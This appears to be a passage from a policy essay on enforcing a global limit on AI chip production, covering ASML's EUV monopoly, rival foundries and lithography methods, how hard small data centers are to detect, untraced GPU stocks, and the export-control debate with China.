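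According to The Economist, ASML denied the claim, telling American officials that it knew the location of all 340 EUV machines it had ever made, including 26 out of service, and that none was in China. It said that only ASML could transport the machines, that it monitored them online, and that its own engineers handled the parts it sent to customers. It also said it had never sent China any component specially designed for an EUV machine. Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, said in early July that his government wasn't investigating the claim.

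No evidence for the allegation has become public, and ASML says it has received none. Some people briefed on it told The Economist it was unverified but "not unfounded". Many industry experts think it highly unlikely that a whole machine reached China, though some believe related components might have, through ASML's suppliers or other companies.

Stolen components would help Chinese engineers develop their own lithography machines more than they would help factories make chips. A single machine probably couldn't support volume production for long without ASML's parts and service, but engineers could take it apart and copy what they found. They could also study individual components, and ASML's online monitoring wouldn't detect parts that had never been inside a finished machine. Inspectors enforcing a limit on lithography would therefore have to watch Zeiss and other suppliers as well as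 ASML.

### New suppliers outside China

Samsung, Intel and Rapidus are the main companies outside China that might replace TSMC. Samsung plans to make Tesla's future AI chip in Taylor, Texas. Intel began volume production with its 18A process in Arizona in 2025, the year the US government took a stake of about 10% in it. Rapidus, which Japan's government has funded heavily since 2022, made its first 2 nm test transistors in Hokkaido in 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. A new foundry usually needs years to raise its yields, so Rapidus is unlikely to matter much for AI before about 2030.

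The most ambitious plan is Terafab, which Elon Musk announced in 2026 as part of his efforts to get chips for Tesla and his other companies. ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, compared Terafab's likely demand to that of factories making millions of wafers a month (Zafar, 2026, *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race*).

Even 1 million wafers a month would be 12 million a year, more than three times all foundries' leading-edge output in 2025. If each wafer needed 20 EUV exposures, Terafab would need 160 EUV machines running at full speed, or about 480 at a third of that speed, which is closer to what real factories achieve. ASML plans to make about 110 machines in 2028. Terafab would need all of ASML's output for one and a half to four years, leaving none for TSMC, Samsung and the memory makers. A project of that size can't open before the 2030s, though a much smaller first factory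 could.

All of these companies would buy their EUV machines from ASML. The more successful they are, the less Taiwan could achieve by restricting TSMC, and the more important ASML would become. A government that wanted to be able to enforce a pause later would therefore have more reason to protect its influence over lithography than over any one foundry.

A few companies are trying to replace ASML's method. Since 2023, Canon has sold a nanoimprint machine, which presses a pattern into the coating on the wafer like a stamp. Canon says the machine can print the smallest features of 5 nm chips, but stamping leaves more defects than projecting light, and no foundry is known to use it for leading-edge processors. Substrate, an American startup, announced an X-ray method in October 2025 and hoped to produce chips in 2028. Another American company, xLight, is developing particle accelerators that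 would replace the tin-based source of EUV light in ASML's machines but not the machines themselves.

None of these companies has shown that its method works in volume production. ASML's experience suggests that getting from a working demonstration to reliable factory machines takes about a decade, so a rival is unlikely to supply AI chips in large numbers before the mid-2030s. Substrate would have to move much faster than ASML did to meet its date.

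### The enforcement breaking point

A production limit can also lose its effect while the chokepoints remain intact, because fewer chips are needed to break an agreement as algorithms improve. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory examine which parts of enforcement fail first as this happens.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks for inspectors: keeping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. Each task may have an enforcement breaking point, the amount of compute below which a policy can no longer stop projects that a treaty forbids.

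Production control has no clear point at which it would stop working. Inspectors can follow every chip from the factory to a data center whether the treaty allows 100,000 chips in one place or 100. Stealing 100 chips would be easier than stealing 100,000, but tracking would still work. Secret factories might eventually become possible if dangerous AI needed only simple chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centers to become undetectable well before that, because even a small chip factory is easier to find than a hidden data center.

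Smaller data centers are much harder to detect. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of data centers of different sizes. The last column shows how much training each could do in 100 days if every H100 achieved a quarter of its peak speed.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Training in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling equipment, difficult to conceal | 4 × 10^26 FLOP |
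| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building | 4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 × 10^23 FLOP |

The estimate that satellites become unreliable below about 10 megawatts comes from a single study by Joshua Clymer, who built software to recognize data centers in satellite images. The software found every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better by combining images with informants, sales records and electricity data, though electricity data also becomes less useful at small sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.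 Deliberate concealment makes detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Some treaty proposals already set compute limits that could be reached with too few chips for satellites to detect. In 100 days, about 230 H100s could reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP, and about 2,300 could reach the 10^25 FLOP limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss. Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, which would take about 230,000 H100s. Satellites could help enforce that limit today, but enforcing the stricter ones would require other evidence.

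Grok 4's training run would have needed about 116,000 H100s for 100 days in 2025. If the compute required keeps halving every eight months, 10,000 H100s will be enough to match the result by late 2027, and 1,000 by early 2030. The plausible range for the halving time is five to 14 months, so 10,000 could be enough as early as the beginning of 2027 or as late as 2029. Grok 4 isn't the kind of dangerous system that supporters of a pause fear. If such a system needed ten times as much compute, each central date would be a little over two years later.

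More efficient chips also make detection harder. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation. If that held for training, a 10 MW site with Rubin chips could do the work of a 54 MW site with the previous generation. A production limit would prevent this by keeping the new chips off the market, but it wouldn't stop improvements in algorithms.

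Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments have agreed on a control regime and ask only whether it could work technically. They acknowledge that legal and commercial obstacles might make it fail sooner. Their confidence in production control also depends on the supply chain staying concentrated, which they expect for the coming years. That seems right outside China, but Chinese factories would be a problem from the beginning unless China joined.

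### Chips without known owners

Every year without a limit also adds to the number of chips that inspectors would have to find. According to Epoch AI, 20.2 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and it could name the owners of 15.7 million. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them smaller known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, think investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

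Inspectors could know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers, which relies on permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15% of the total. The catalog targets the largest sites, so inspectors with legal powers and the owners' cooperation could find many more.

A million H100-equivalents could do a training run about nine times the size of Grok 4's in 100 days, if one owner had them all and could connect them. They are more likely spread among many owners, but a tenth of them in one place would be enough for a run almost as large as Grok 4's.

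If the untraced share stayed at about 5% while the total kept growing 2.5-fold a year, there would be 2.5 million untraced H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 6 million a year later. A tracking system that covered every new chip would keep the untraced number from growing, even without a cap on production. Inspectors would then have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

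Hidden chips would wear out, and owners couldn't easily replace them under a production limit. But if a tenth failed each year while algorithms kept improving at their past rate, the remaining chips could do more each year than the larger stock had done the year before.

### Whether tight limits speed up rivals

Fouquet has become the best-known critic of cutting off customers completely. In November 2026 he told Semafor's *Future Proof* program that governments need export controls to protect very advanced technology, but shouldn't leave a country with so little hope that it doubles or triples its own research effort. 观察者网's *阿斯麦CEO耍心机* (2026) reports that he favored continuing to sell older machines to China to keep the country a generation behind and dependent on Western equipment. He also said that ASML had held close to 100% of the Chinese market for almost 30 years.

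The market share is good evidence for part of the argument. While Chinese chipmakers could buy ASML's machines, they had little reason to risk their production on Chinese ones, and lithography companies need their machines to be used in real factories to find and fix the faults. Blocking ASML's sales to China gives Chinese toolmakers those customers. Yangtze Memory's turn to Chinese equipment after the 2022 American export controls fits this pattern.

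ASML also has a large commercial interest in the argument. Its sales in China more than doubled in one quarter of 2026, while Washington was trying to restrict them (Rochefort, *Les ventes d’ASML en Chine bondissent de 109 %*, 2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, 2026). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, makes the same case and plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Xinhua, *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions*, 2026).

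Fouquet emphasized a different effect two years earlier. *ASML CEO* (Sterling, 2024) reports that in a September 2024 speech he argued that existing restrictions were slowing Chinese chipmaking and called the American campaign increasingly "economically motivated". That July he had said China was a decade behind the United States in chip technology and that he expected it to struggle to copy EUV machines, according to Fortune (2024). The two positions are compatible, because a restriction can slow chip production now while encouraging rivals who will succeed later, but each time Fouquet emphasized the effect that supported fewer restrictions.

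People who favor tighter controls reply that China is already trying as hard as it can. Its government set up its main chip investment fund in 2014, five years before the Dutch stopped EUV sales. They argue that selling China older machines doesn't make it try less hard, and gives SMIC the equipment it needs to make advanced chips with DUV. The Economist reports that some American experts think DUV could let China produce the millions of chips it needs to catch up in AI. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, wants a legal ban rather than requests to companies.

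The Chinese reaction to the interview supports this reply. Guancha (观察者网), a nationalist news site, presented Fouquet's remarks as revealing his real scheme. If officials in Beijing already see the sale of older machines as a way to keep China dependent, buying them won't make China give up on developing its own.

How much this dispute matters depends on the length of the pause. If governments need a five-year pause, denying China equipment now is worth more than preventing a Chinese EUV industry in 2036. If the pause is meant to last decades, Fouquet's warning is much more serious.

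### What a limit on every buyer would encourage

The controls so far have given mainly China a reason to replace Western suppliers. A limit on all buyers would give the United States the same reason, and it has far more money and already makes important parts of the EUV machine. American technology companies could fund three times ASML's annual research budget with less than 2% of what they are expected to invest in 2027. Replacing ASML would still be slow, because a new company would have to learn how to make Zeiss's mirrors and many other things.

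Whether anyone replicated the supply chain would depend on who imposed the limit. If the Netherlands acted alone, Washington would probably pay for an American replacement for Dutch chipmaking machines, and Japan and South Korea might join it. If the main governments agreed on the limit together, they would have much less reason to replicate the supply chain, and each would have to prohibit its own companies from doing so.

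How long the leverage lasts would also depend on what the limit covers. Carmakers and phone companies would want a new supplier if a limit on lithography threatened their chips, but they would have little reason to pay for one if the limit covered only HBM and packaging for AI. Investors would also be less likely to fund a rival lithography machine that takes ten years to develop if they expected ASML to sell freely again in three. An expected end date would have less effect on Chinese state funding, because China doesn't trust foreign suppliers even when they are allowed to sell.

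### Would replication take more than a decade?

The evidence on EUV lithography supports Scher and colleagues' estimate that rebuilding a dismantled chip supply chain could take a decade or more. More than six years after the Dutch stopped EUV sales to China, China's prototype machine had made no chips. ASML took 12 years to get from demonstration machines to volume production.

The claim is much weaker for other steps. TechInsights found a 7 nm chip from SMIC in 2022, less than two years after the United States put the company on its export blacklist. CXMT is on course to reach 30,000 HBM wafers a month two years after the HBM controls. But SMIC and CXMT already had factories full of foreign equipment and kept buying more. A country that had to start without ASML's DUV machines or American etching tools would take far longer.

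Most proposals would leave this equipment in place because they would still allow production of phone chips and ordinary memory. TSMC or SK Hynix could therefore return to making AI chips within months if their governments left the agreement. Only a proposal like Krueger's, which would dismantle advanced factories, could delay the countries that now have those factories by a decade.

The table gives estimates of how long each chokepoint would remain useful if a limit began at the end of 2026. "Years left" means the time until buyers cut off by the limit could get a substantial supply from someone else. The estimates for processors and packaging assume that TSMC's rivals are free to expand, and the estimate for memory assumes that China stays out. None of the estimates account for installed chips or better algorithms, which could make a limit ineffective sooner.

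| Chokepoint | Main threat | Estimated years left |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines (ASML) | A Chinese machine developed from the Shenzhen prototype | 5–10 |
| Immersion DUV machines (mainly ASML) | Chinese machines, or Nikon if Japan stayed out | 3–6 |
| Leading-edge processors (TSMC) | Samsung and Intel; SMIC already supplies Huawei | 2–4, and close to none for China |
| High-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron) | CXMT and other Chinese memory makers | 3–4 |
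| Advanced packaging (TSMC) | Intel, ASE and Amkor | 1–2 |
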